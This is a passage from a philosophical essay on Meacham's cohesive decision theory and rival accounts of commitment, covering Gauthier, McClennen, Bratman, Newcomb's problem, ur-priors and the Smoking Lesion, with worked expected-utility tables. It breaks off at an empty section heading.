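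Suppose the person in Meacham's example, who stopped valuing happiness and now values only money, is offered a lucrative job that would make many people miserable. A colleague who has always valued only money is offered the same job. The two have the same credences, utilities and options. Under cohesive decision theory, the colleague should accept the job, but the person whose values changed should turn it down, because a strategy of accepting it scores badly by her initial utilities, even though she no longer cares about the people it would hurt.

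Greene's restatement of the theory uses the agent's initial credences but doesn't specify that her utilities are initial. If we use her current utilities instead, both women should accept the job. But the theory would still depend on the past through her initial credences. Meacham himself gives a second version in the standard form, in which the agent uses her current utilities and her current beliefs about what her initial credences might have been.

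The difference matters for Skyrms's test of whether a rule recommends itself, because the test depends on the strategies that describe the behavior of the rule's followers. No single strategy can describe both the woman who turns down the job and the colleague who accepts it, because they face the same decision problem. Meacham claims that cohesive decision theory passes the test, but he says in a footnote that we should be cautious about this claim, since the test presupposes rules of the standard form. He notes that the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen don't have that form either.

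## Plans actually made and plans one would have made

Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen agree with Meacham that what a person should do now can depend on her past. But they mostly ask what she actually planned or resolved to do, whereas Meacham asks which plan would have been best. His theory can require her to follow a plan she never considered. The difference is easy to miss because sensible people often adopt the best plan, but it matters when someone faces a choice she didn't expect. Gauthier's later work also differs from Meacham's theory when a good plan has turned out badly.

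### Assurances and the toxin

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts David Hume's story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and her neighbor's will be ready a week later. Both would do better harvesting the two fields together than working alone. The neighbor will help her only if he believes she will help him in return, and he can tell whether she intends to. She doesn't care about him and will move to Florida after the harvest, so once he has helped her, she will have nothing to gain by helping him. If at each point she does whatever is best for her from then on, she can't sincerely assure him that she will help, and both end up harvesting alone.

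Gauthier rejects the excuse that this is the best a rational farmer can do, which resembles what Arntzenius and colleagues say of Eve. A rational person is able to do many things that she has no good reason to do, so being rational doesn't limit her options as a bad back would. He concludes that the farmer has misunderstood her reasons. She wants her life to go as well as possible, so she should deliberate in whatever way best serves that aim overall, counting the effects of the acts that this way of deliberating makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On his view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, so she should help her neighbor, even though by then she would do better to leave for Florida.

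He says the same about Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A rich donor will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin in the morning, and he is very hard to fool. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning you will either have the money or not, so drinking it seems pointless. But if you know you won't drink it, you can't intend to.

Gauthier points out that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth set to release the toxin at eight, if this would convince the donor. Making up your mind to drink would get you the same million without the uncomfortable night. Many people will agree that it would be rational to make up your mind, if you could, but deny that it would be rational to drink. Gauthier replies that they leave a rational person with the task of "outwitting her own rationality". The Stanford Encyclopedia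 of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised in 2025) reports that there is no widespread agreement that drinking is rational, and some philosophers count this verdict against Gauthier's view.

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) contains an earlier and less restricted version of the idea. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the book argues that it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with people who share it, because this gives one the highest utility one can get in dealing with them, and that it is then rational to act on the disposition. In Greene's restatement, an agent should perform an act if following a plan that includes it maximized expected utility at some earlier time. The agent need not have adopted the plan, so this version is closer to Meacham's theory than MacIntosh's summary is.

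In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis insists that whether it is rational to intend an act and whether it is rational to do it are separate questions, and he refuses to infer the answer to either from the other. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly say that Eve should bind herself to stop if she can, but should take the next piece if she can't.

### A threat that fails

Threats create a harder case than assurances, because a person has to carry out a threat only if it didn't work. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* describes a nation that is confident it can deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, provided it really intends to. Suppose the nation would lose 100 from an attack and another 50 from retaliating. A sincere threat cuts the chance of an attack from 50% to 5%. The rival can tell whether the nation would retaliate, so a bluff has no effect.

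| Plan | Chance of attack | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Make no threat, or bluff | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−100) = −50 |
| Threaten, and retaliate if attacked | 0.05 | 0.05 × (−150) = −7.5 |

The nation makes a sincere threat, and the rival attacks anyway. Retaliating would now increase the nation's loss from 100 to 150 and achieve nothing, so standard decision theory recommends against it. Cohesive decision theory recommends retaliating, because from the initial standpoint the plan to threaten and retaliate was better by 42.5. Gauthier's 1986 proposal also recommends retaliating.

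Derek Parfit (2001) describes an extreme case. A man who always carries out his threats hopes to enslave a woman by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, which she does. In a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. On the earlier view, it is rational for her to keep the coconut, even though she knows that he will then kill them both. According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

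In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier adds that a person should carry out a commitment only if she will then be better off than she would have expected to be if she had never made it. The farmer meets this condition, since exchanging help is better for her than harvesting alone. So does someone who has received a million dollars and has to be ill for a day. The nation doesn't meet it, because if it retaliates it will have lost 150. Without the threat, it would have expected to lose 50 and would have lost 100 at worst.

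The condition applies only to acts that restrict what one can consistently intend. Gauthier calls a later act "intentionally compatible" with an earlier one if the person could have performed the earlier act intentionally while consciously intending the later one. Buying a plane ticket is compatible with not flying, because someone could buy a ticket she didn't intend to use, but sincerely assuring a neighbor of help isn't compatible with refusing to help. Once the farmer has given the assurance, she should choose the best act compatible with it, as long as she ends up better off than if she had never given it.

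The nation is worse off under the new condition before anyone attacks. If it accepts Gauthier's later view, it knows that it wouldn't retaliate, so it can't sincerely threaten to. It therefore faces a 50% chance of attack and expects to lose 50 instead of 7.5.

Gauthier accepts this because of what a person has learned by the time she must carry out a commitment. When the farmer has to help, she knows that her assurance worked, whereas a nation that has to retaliate knows that its threat failed and that it would have done better not to make it. He thinks carrying out the threat would disregard this knowledge. But the nation knew from the start that the threat had a 5% chance of failing, and its plan covered that possibility. The attack shows that the nation was unlucky, not necessarily that its plan was a mistake. Gauthier concedes that a person may even have expected her threat to fail,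 and that no account of reasons can guarantee that someone who acts on them will do best as judged from every point in time.

His condition also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose the farmer has a 0.8 probability of being lucky and will find out whether she is only after her neighbor has helped. Exchanging help is worth 8 to her if she is lucky and 0 if she isn't, while working alone is worth 5. An unconditional assurance would be worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to her. But if she is unlucky, honoring it will leave her with 0, less than the 5 she would get by working alone, so on the later view she should not honor it. The most she can sincerely offer is to help if she is lucky. Her neighbor values being helped in return at 10, not being helped in return at 0, and working alone at 9. Her offer is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, so he turns it down, and she gets 5.

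Gauthier partly solves this problem by letting people adopt standing policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Even if retaliation is costly on one occasion, the firm should retaliate if it is still better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose our nation has ten such rivals and a policy of threatening them all. Without the policy, it would expect to lose 10 × 50 = 500. If one rival attacks and the threats deter the other nine, the nation loses 150 when it retaliates. On both Gauthier's later view and cohesive decision theory, it should then retaliate.

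The agreement ends if retaliating would harm the nation enough. Suppose it would lose 800 by retaliating instead of 50. Each threat is still worth making, since it reduces the expected loss from 50 to 0.05 × 900 = 45. But a single failed threat now means a loss of 900, more than the 500 the nation would have expected to lose without a policy. On the later view, the nation shouldn't retaliate, so it can't sincerely adopt the policy. Gauthier excludes what he calls "apocalyptic" threats for this reason. Cohesive decision theory doesn't exclude them, because on that theory only the expected losses matter, and these are 450 with the policy and 500 without it.

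### Resolutions and ordinary plans

On McClennen's theory of resolute choice, someone who sees that a plan is best may resolve to follow it, and it is then rational for her to act on that resolution. Greene compares making a resolution to dropping an anchor, because what the agent should do later depends on which act was part of the best plan when she made the resolution. A nation that has resolved to retaliate will therefore retaliate, as it would under cohesive decision theory.

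McClennen wants to explain the authority of a resolution as a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that the earlier self will be gone when the later one acts, and so can't respond if the later self breaks the bargain. The two therefore can't have the reciprocal relation that a bargain involves.

Bratman's own account starts from what plans do for people with limited time and information. A plan settles a question so that one can stop thinking about it. It then raises further questions about how to carry it out, and it rules out options that don't fit. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or fight with the Free French. The young man doesn't think either value outweighs the other. If he decides to stay and later changes his mind, each decision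 may express something he cares about. But Bratman thinks he governs his own life less by shuffling between them than by sticking to his first decision. In his view, a person who follows through on her plans acts "together" with herself at other times, in a way that partly resembles several people acting together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further condition, which Bratman proposed in 1999. A person should take into account how she will see things at the end of her plan, and normally she shouldn't abandon it if she will regret doing so. This condition supports Thoma's coffee drinker in stopping after one episode, because after the second she will wish she had. It doesn't similarly support drinking the toxin, because someone who already has the million is unlikely to regret having stayed well. The nation is equally unlikely to regret not having retaliated. Bratman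 has since moved further away from resolute choice by suggesting that when a plan conflicts with a person's present preferences, she may be under rational pressure to change the preferences.

Even the modest claim about Sartre's young man is controversial. In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Ferrero (2012) finds it too conservative. He treats an intention as a summary of earlier deliberation. Someone who has little time to think should normally rely on the summary if she believes that it is still warranted, but she may switch to an alternative that she considers equally well supported. Someone who could deliberate instantly with full information would not need such summaries. On this account, plans matter because thinking takes time and effort, and that gives no reason to drink a toxin or leave money in a box.

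Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman made a different criticism of resolute choice in 2012. They consider someone who surfs the web during a break from writing an important memo. One more second of surfing never determines whether she finishes the memo, but if she surfs for long enough, she won't finish. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, she needs neither a plan to stop at a particular time nor the resolve to stick to it. Her project permits her, at many moments, to do something other than what would be best at that moment, and she has to use this permission often enough. Tenenbaum developed the idea into a general theory of instrumental rationality in 2020. It seems well suited to Eve, who could refuse some piece of the apple without having chosen in advance which one, but it doesn't explain why anyone should carry out a threat that has failed.

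### Newcomb's problem without warning

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears about the predictor when someone offers her the boxes, after the prediction has been made. As Greene points out, a resolute chooser has then had no opportunity to commit to a plan, so McClennen's theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking both boxes. Greene describes this as part of a general pattern, which Chrisoula Andreou discussed in 2008, where a rule that requires an actual commitment sometimes does worse than a rule that requires only a hypothetical one.

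The evidential version of cohesive decision theory recommends taking one box. This partly supports Meacham's claim that his theory requires no willpower, plans or foresight, because the agent here has neither a plan nor foresight and the theory still recommends the more lucrative choice.

But ordinary evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box here, so the hypothetical plan isn't needed. A better test is to present her with the transparent-box version without warning. Suppose she sees a million dollars in the first box. An ordinary evidential decision theorist now takes both boxes, and so does a resolute chooser who has made no resolution. Cohesive decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, solely on the basis of a plan she never made.

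| Rule | Opaque box, no warning | Transparent boxes, no warning, million visible | One sincere threat that has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's 1986 proposal, as Greene restates it | Depends on which earlier time counts | Depends on which earlier time counts | Retaliate |
| Gauthier's later view, with causal expected utility | Both boxes | Both boxes | Don't retaliate |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Both boxes | Both boxes | Retaliate |
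| Cohesive decision theory, evidential version | One box | One box | Retaliate |

In the first row, the proposal recommends taking one box if the earlier time comes before the prediction and both boxes if it comes after. Meacham's theory needs a similar choice of standpoint, at least in its causal version.

A defender of McClennen could suggest that a prudent person should resolve early in life to do whatever she would have resolved to do if someone had warned her. She would then leave the $1,000 behind, as long as she made this general resolution before the prediction. Gauthier could recommend a standing policy with the same content. This would remove most of the practical difference between these views and Meacham's. But it would also mean that two people facing the same boxes, who would otherwise make the same choices, should act differently just because one of them once made a general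 resolution.

### Whether a plan that nobody made can matter

The natural objection to cohesive decision theory is that people aren't bound by plans they never made. If you would have promised to lend a friend your car, but she never asked, you don't break a promise by driving it to work. The farmer's neighbor helped because she had promised him she would. The woman looking at the million made no such promise, and she may wonder why she should pass up $1,000 to follow a plan she would have made but didn't.

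Meacham answers a related complaint, that people should do what seems reasonable by their current credences and not by their initial ones. If "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the complaint assumes that cohesive decision theory is false. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, people who follow that theory already do what is reasonable by their current credences. This reply shows that the complaint doesn't refute the theory, but it gives no reason to accept it. Meacham's case for the theory is that its results are more plausible than those of standard decision theory.

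A better answer starts with what an actual plan contributes. Ferrero considers a rule that people should do something simply because they earlier intended to. Under this rule, it would be rational to carry out an intention even if one saw no good grounds for it, so people could create reasons out of nothing, which philosophers call bootstrapping. We could avoid this by requiring that the person still see adequate grounds for the act. But then those grounds seem to be enough by themselves, which makes the earlier intention irrelevant. Gauthier thinks the farmer should help because giving and honoring the assurance is the best course of action she could have chosen, as it already was before she gave it, and not merely because she said she would help.

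Someone who prefers actual plans can reply that the assurance mattered because the neighbor relied on it. But in the surprise version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor also relied on how the woman would respond to a full box. She could have been disposed to leave the $1,000 without ever thinking about predictors. If an assurance matters because it got the farmer her help, it is hard to see why a disposition that got the woman her million should matter less just because she never put it into words.

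This also explains why cohesive decision theory doesn't require people to pretend they have made commitments. Suppose our nation sends its threat by a messenger who may get lost, and only a threat that arrives can deter the rival. If the messenger got lost before the attack, and the nation knows this, retaliating would leave it 50 worse off and couldn't have deterred the rival. The best strategy is to retaliate only if the threat arrived, so the nation shouldn't retaliate in this case, even though it would have been better if the rival had received the threat.

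The answer works best against people who already accept Gauthier's reasoning about the toxin. They think a person can have reason to do something bad for her because being willing to do it got her something better, and they would have to explain why she must also have formed an intention. The answer has less force against Bratman and Ferrero, who value actual plans because they help organize a life or save thought. A plan nobody made can't do either. It has no force against Lewis, who would say that being disposed to leave the $1,000 may well be worth a million dollars, but that whether to leave it is a separate question.

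## Choosing the earlier standpoint

When someone has made a plan, we can ask what she believed and wanted at the time. If nobody made the plan, there is no such time, so a theory that relies on plans of this kind has to specify a standpoint, meaning the credences and utilities that make one plan the best. The other views in this dispute also need a standpoint.

| View | Standpoint | When it gives out |
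|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius and colleagues | The agent's own, when a binding act becomes available | She never gets a binding act |
| Gauthier's 1986 proposal | The agent's own, at some earlier time | The proposal doesn't say which time |
| McClennen's resolute choice | The agent's own, when she makes a resolution | She never made one |
| Meacham, first reading | The first credences she ever had | She had no first moment, or began life with evidence |
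| Meacham, second reading | Her ur-prior, the credences she ought to have with no evidence | Several ur-priors may be equally rational |
| Meacham, third reading | The initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation | It is unclear how much of her situation the ideal subject shares |

Arntzenius and colleagues have the easiest task. If Eve can bind herself when Satan offers the first piece, she picks a plan by the credences and utilities she has then and has nothing left to decide afterwards, so they don't have to explain why she should defer to an earlier standpoint. But binding helps only if the opportunity comes early enough. Before Gretel learns which cell the dart hit, she would commit to declining the second bet. If she can bind herself only afterwards, binding is no use to her, because she already wants that bet.

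Taken literally, Gauthier's 1986 proposal can require incompatible acts because it doesn't specify which earlier time counts. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist should take one box as judged from her standpoint before the prediction, but both boxes as judged from her standpoint just after it. Both times are earlier than her choice, so the proposal needs to specify one.

McClennen chooses as the earlier standpoint the moment when the agent resolved to follow the plan. This has the advantage that the agent herself endorsed the plan then, but the date depends on when she happened to think about the matter. If the predictor acts on Tuesday, an agent who resolved on Monday may have to choose differently from one who resolved on Wednesday.

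### First credences

Cohesive decision theory avoids these accidents of timing by going back to the earliest possible standpoint. An agent's initial credences are literally the first she ever had. Meacham is uncomfortable with this reading because using her first credences seems as arbitrary as using her last. A newborn may also have no opinions about predictors, and any she did have would be an odd basis for an adult's choices.

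Some possible agents never had first credences. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, a later paper about updating beliefs, mentions immortals who have always existed and people who live on a closed loop in time. On the face-value reading, cohesive decision theory would recommend nothing to these agents.

Other agents have evidence from the start, like the later paper's example of a robot that starts up with information already in its memory. Suppose two robots follow the evidential version of cohesive decision theory in Newcomb's problem, and both know that the first box contains the million. One started up with this knowledge, and the other acquired it a second later.

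By the first robot's initial credences, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, so it should take both. The second robot did not initially know what was in the box. By its initial credences, always taking one box is worth $990,000 and always taking both is worth $11,000, so it should take only one.

The first robot's choice agrees with what Meacham says about an evidential decision theorist who can bind herself but whose initial credences encode the contents of the boxes. The two must agree because cohesive decision theory recommends whatever the agent would have bound herself to do. Meacham's defense, that such an agent never expects to gain by taking one box, also applies to the first robot, but it doesn't explain why a one-second delay should reverse what a robot ought to do.

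### Ur-priors

Meacham finds it more attractive to identify the initial credences with the agent's ur-prior. The information in a robot's memory is evidence, so the robot's ur-prior excludes it no matter when the robot acquired it. On this view, both robots should leave the $1,000. Immortals can have an ur-prior too, since it doesn't describe any moment in their lives.

It is harder to say what fixes an agent's ur-prior. One option in the later paper is to accept any function that, conditionalized on her evidence at each time, yields her credences at that time. For a robot that has always known about the million, far too many functions pass this test. They have to match its credences about worlds where the box is full, but they can treat worlds where it is empty in any way, so only some of them make taking one box strong evidence of a full box.

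Meacham favors a different option for belief, which he calls evidential standards. These represent roughly what a person currently finds plausible apart from her evidence, corrected where her standards are irrational. They can change without her learning anything new, as when a scientist comes to care more about simplicity and so finds a different theory more plausible.

That flexibility is useful in a theory of belief but awkward for cohesive decision theory, which coordinates a person's choices by having her assess them all from one standpoint. If her standards change between two choices, the best strategy may change too, and she can lose in much the same way as someone who follows standard decision theory.

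An agent whose standpoint never changes has trouble with new ideas, though. Someone who has never imagined a predictor has no initial credences about one. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that agents revise their priors when they become aware of new possibilities, then use the revised priors to reassess their commitments. A woman who first hears of the predictor while looking at the million would add predictors to her prior but leave out the fact that the box is full. She would have to separate what she has just thought of from what she has just learned, which may be difficult when both happen at once.

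### Whether there is only one ur-prior

Objective Bayesians think everyone has the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians think rational people can have different ones. The disagreement can affect what cohesive decision theory recommends even to people who now agree about everything relevant.

Suppose there are two predictors, and each visitor meets only one of them. The ordinary predictor offers two transparent boxes. The second holds $1,000, and she puts a million dollars in the first if she forecasts that the visitor, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000. The contrary predictor offers no boxes and pays a million dollars to visitors she forecasts would take both full boxes from the ordinary predictor. Both predictors are 99% accurate. Two women have each met the ordinary predictor and can see the million. Neither has any information about how common the two kinds of predictor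 are. One woman's ur-prior gives a 0.6 chance of meeting the ordinary predictor, and the other's gives 0.4.

| If the first box is full | Value if she meets the ordinary predictor | Value if she meets the contrary one | Score with ur-prior 0.6 | Score with ur-prior 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $990,010 | $10,000 | $598,006 | $402,004 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $990,000 | $402,600 | $598,400 |

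The first woman should leave the $1,000 and the second should take it, even though they have the same evidence, want the same things, and are both certain that they have met the ordinary predictor. People with different priors often come to agree in their beliefs as evidence accumulates. But these women already agree about which predictor they have met, so more evidence about that can't bring their choices together.

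If there is only one rational ur-prior, at least one of the women has the wrong one, and they ought to make the same choice. Meacham uses the name Evidential Uniqueness for the general claim that any total body of evidence, presumably including none, makes exactly one set of credences rational. *Impermissive Bayesianism* calls Bayesians impermissive if their accounts entail this claim and permissive otherwise. Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, put the question as how much slack rationality leaves us.

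The case for slack is easiest to see with scientific theories. If the evidence fits two theories, one simpler and the other unifying more phenomena, it seems reasonable people could disagree about which is more likely to be true. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* presses permissivists to explain when and why a body of evidence permits more than one attitude to a claim.

Cohesive decision theory faces a problem whether or not Uniqueness is true. If it is true, what the women should do depends on how likely someone with no evidence should think she is to meet one kind of predictor and not the other, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out what that probability is. If Uniqueness is false, the theory can require two equally rational people in the same situation to do opposite things, and neither could justify her choice by pointing to anything she has learned. Greene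 raises a further problem for the causal version, which is that someone with no evidence wouldn't know whether the prediction had already been made.

### An ideal subject's starting point

The third reading, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, uses the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. It makes cohesive decision theory a kind of ideal observer theory, on which a person should do what an idealized judge would endorse. An agent who started life with foolish opinions isn't bound by them. But if the ideal subject's situation includes the first robot's memory, its credences again encode the contents of the box. If it doesn't, the ideal subject has no evidence either, and it is unclear how its credences would differ from an ur-prior.

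One could instead start from the agent's own first credences and correct them only as much as rationality requires. Several corrected versions may then be equally close to the original. Suppose there are two such versions for the woman who must put $50 in either a safari box or a scuba box on Monday and take one box on Tuesday. The money is worth 1 to her. The two versions have different implications about the weather, so the safari is worth 12 and the diving 10 on one version, while the safari is worth 10 and the diving 12 on the other.

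If she uses the first version on Monday, she puts the money in the safari box. If she then uses the second on Tuesday, she takes the scuba box, because 12 without the money is better than 10 with it. She goes diving without the $50 when she could have gone diving with it, which is worse according to both versions.

In the later paper, Meacham calls the underlying difficulty the Quantifier Problem. A rule of this kind should hold a person to the same corrected version over time, tell her what to do after she has made a mistake, and not favor one of several equally good versions. He shows that no formulation of the rule can do all three, and he is inclined to give up either the consistency over time or the neutrality between versions.

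A theory of choice can't easily give up the consistency, because without it the woman loses her $50. The theory would have to favor one version, but nothing seems to justify favoring either. Evidential Uniqueness would solve the problem by leaving only one rational version, so defenders of cohesive decision theory have a reason to hope it is true.

### Averaging over possible initial credences

On any of these readings, the agent may not know what her initial credences were or ought to have been. Meacham's second formula allows for this by using only her current state of mind:

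CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

Each icᵢ is a candidate for her initial credences, and cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that this candidate is the right one. The inner sum scores a strategy using one candidate, as the first formula does, except that u stands for her current utilities. The outer sum averages these scores, giving more weight to those from candidates she thinks more likely.

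Suppose a woman faces the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, with an opaque box, and uses the evidential reading. On one candidate prior, the contents of the box are uncertain and her choice is evidence about them. On the other, the box certainly contains the million. Her credence in the first prior is 0.7.

| Strategy | Contents open | Million certainly there | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.7 × 990,000 + 0.3 × 1,000,000 = $993,000 |
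| Both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 | 0.7 × 11,000 + 0.3 × 1,001,000 = $308,000 |

She should take one box, which gains her $979,000 by the first candidate and costs her only $1,000 by the second. It therefore has the higher average whenever her credence in the first candidate exceeds 1/980, or about 0.001.

Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so if she has always conditionalized, she can't have started out certain of the million and now doubt it. On the face-value reading, then, the example best fits someone who is certain of the million now but can't remember whether she always was. Suppose she is 99% sure that she always was. Taking one box still scores $999,900 and taking both scores $991,100, so she should leave the $1,000. If in fact she always was certain, then by the first formula she should have taken it. A slight doubt about her past certainty therefore changes what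 she ought to do, even though she is certain what is in the boxes.

This looks less strange if the candidates are ur-priors. She is then uncertain about what she ought to believe without evidence, and her current credences reflect how plausible she finds each answer. Meacham's later paper suggests a similar average for people who are unsure what their evidence supports. The formula's result still depends on her present opinions, so two people who disagree about which ur-prior is rational may have to choose differently.

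### Initial or current utilities

The first formula uses the agent's initial utilities and the second uses her current ones. This makes no difference for Eve or the women with the predictors, whose values stay the same, but it matters for the woman who stopped valuing happiness and came to value only money. If we use her initial utilities, she should turn down the lucrative but harmful job, which seems right.

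But suppose she had instead started out caring only about money and come to care about happiness. She should then take the job according to her initial utilities, even though she now cares about the people it would hurt. Initial utilities seemed to give the right answer before only because her earlier values were better than her later ones.

Arntzenius and colleagues note that binding helps people who, like Ulysses, expect their values to be distorted and want to resist this. But a miser who foresees becoming generous might want to resist that change too, so we can't tell from the earlier standpoint alone which changes are distortions.

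Using current utilities lets people outgrow their earlier values but doesn't help them resist temptation. At the start of the coffee break, the second formula favors watching one episode and stopping, so the woman starts the show. After the first episode, the formula uses her new utilities and recommends that she keep watching, so she watches two episodes, as a naive chooser would.

Stopping is best by the utilities she had at the start of the break. But these aren't her initial utilities in Meacham's sense either, unless her first preferences in life covered coffee breaks. He suggests that we could use an ideal subject's initial utilities, which would presumably rule out the miser's values. That fits badly with his statement that decision theory isn't an account of what preferences people ought to have.

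The most natural combination may be an ur-prior with current utilities. We can ask what a person should believe before she has any evidence, but there is no obvious way to remove the evidence from what she ultimately values. This combination helps people who lose money because of what they learn, but people who lose money because of what they come to want would need a separate argument for sticking to their plans.

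### One strategy for every possible agent

Meacham ends his footnote by extending the theory from one person at different times to different people. A global comprehensive strategy assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. Global cohesive decision theory tells each agent to do her part in the global strategy with the highest score, where the score is

GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) × u(wⱼ)

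GCS is the proposition that everyone acts in accordance with the global strategy. Each oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective ur-prior, the one every agent ought to share. Meacham assumes that an objective ur-prior exists because otherwise he would have to choose one agent's prior for everyone to use.

Greene recounts a game of Thomas Schelling's that shows what this could achieve. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if their answers match. Suppose they instead win $20 each for matching on heads and $10 each for matching on tails. Standard decision theory allows both to say "tails" if each is confident that the other will. Global cohesive decision theory requires both to say "heads", because that is the best global strategy.

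The theory requires this even of a player who has good evidence that the other will say "tails". It scores a global strategy by assuming that everyone follows it, just as the ordinary theory assumed that the alcoholic would refuse a drink once she got to the bar. But here the player depends on someone else's compliance, which she cannot control.

The theory also depends on people wanting compatible things. Suppose each of two selfish strangers can keep a dollar or give it up, in which case the other receives $3. By each stranger's utilities, the best global strategy is the one where they keep their own dollar and the other gives theirs up. Each does their part in the strategy they rank best, so both end up with $1, when they would have had $3 each if both had given. A shared ur-prior doesn't help them, because the formula still uses each agent's own utilities.

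Even people with the same aims may fail to coordinate if their credences about the objective ur-prior differ, since they may then rank global strategies differently. They may also fail when two global strategies are equally good. In Schelling's original game, the prize is the same for heads and tails, so it is equally good for both players to say "heads" or for both to say "tails". Each player may act on either strategy, and if they pick different ones, they win nothing. Greene reports that a large majority of people say "heads", although the formula gives them no reason to prefer it to "tails".

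## Choosing between the causal and the evidential version

Even after we settle whose credences and utilities to use, Meacham leaves open how to read the colon in the cohesive formula. On the evidential version, a strategy can score well just because following it is evidence of something good. On the causal version, the agent holds fixed whatever the strategy can't influence.

The causal and evidential versions agree about the transparent boxes because, viewed from before the prediction, following a strategy both indicates and influences what is predicted. They can disagree when something is correlated with the agent's strategy but isn't caused by it.

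### Greene's two tests

Greene thinks of decision theory as an experimental science in which we vary one thing in a thought experiment and see what changes as a result. If we vary the act in Newcomb's problem and hold the prediction fixed, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory that people follow, the predictions change too, and people whose theory recommends taking one box usually get $1 million. Greene prefers the second experiment because he finds it odd to regard a person's rationality as a hindrance to her.

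He derives two tests from this. A good theory should recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it should recommend the counterpart of taking both boxes in medical cases such as the Smoking Lesion, where Susan enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is correlated with lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, adds that chance determines who develops the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it.

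Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, that everyone with it gets cancer and nobody else does, and that smoking is worth 10 to Susan and cancer −100.

| Strategy | Chance of the lesion, evidential | Score, evidential | Chance of the lesion, causal | Score, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.9 | 10 − 90 = −80 | 0.5 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Don't smoke | 0.1 | −10 | 0.5 | −50 |

On the evidential calculation, she should give up smoking because abstaining would be evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. But neither abstaining nor adopting a theory that recommends abstaining can remove a lesion, so she would lose the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing. Greene therefore concludes that cohesive decision theory passes the second test only if we read the colon causally.

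Greene gives another argument against evidential expected utility in the 2013 work. Ordinary evidential decision theory recommends one box when the agent can't see whether the million is there and both boxes when she can, even though she knows beforehand that it would recommend both whatever she saw. The argument doesn't apply to the evidential version of cohesive decision theory, which recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the million is visible. Greene's case against that version therefore depends on the Smoking Lesion.

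### The tickle defense

Evidential decision theorists can reply with the tickle defense, which says that Susan has better evidence about the lesion than her own choice. Ellery Eells argued that a common cause like the lesion can affect what a rational person does only through her beliefs and desires. If the lesion gives her an urge to smoke, she can notice the urge before she decides. Suppose 90% of people who feel the urge have the lesion, whether or not they give in to it. Once Susan notices the urge, smoking scores 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining scores −90, so she should smoke.

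She may not feel anything as distinct as a tickle. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that Eells thought she would still have a "metatickle", because a person who knows her own beliefs and desires can anticipate her choice. Making the choice then gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

The defense is awkward for anyone who wants to pass both of Greene's tests. If an agent's beliefs and desires also explain the prediction in Newcomb's problem, she can examine them before choosing, and her choice will then give her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. Eells accepted that an evidential decision theorist should then take both boxes. Critics have used models of deliberation as a process in time to argue that the defense fails. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that it works for the deliberative processes that an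 adequate account of rational deliberation leads to.

Cohesive decision theory can use Eells's idea without accepting his conclusion about Newcomb's problem. A comprehensive strategy specifies what Susan does if she feels the urge and what she does if she doesn't. If the lesion works only by producing the urge, it affects which decision problem she faces but not which strategy she follows. From her initial standpoint, her strategy is then no evidence about the lesion, and the chance that she has it is 0.5 whichever strategy she follows. Always smoking therefore scores −40 and never smoking scores −50 on the evidential version too. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts how she would respond to the boxes, so her strategy is still strong evidence of what they contain. The evidential version therefore passes both tests if the lesion works only by producing the urge.

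In the Smoking Lesion, the evidential version's recommendation depends on whether the lesion influences which strategy the agent adopts. Eells suggested that a common cause couldn't affect someone's act by changing her decision rule. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws no arrow from the lesion to the agent's decision theory, but calls this a reasonable assumption that could be dropped. If the lesion did make people more likely to adopt strategies that recommend smoking, adopting a strategy of never smoking would again be evidence of not having the lesion, and the evidential version would recommend it.

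### Before or after the prediction

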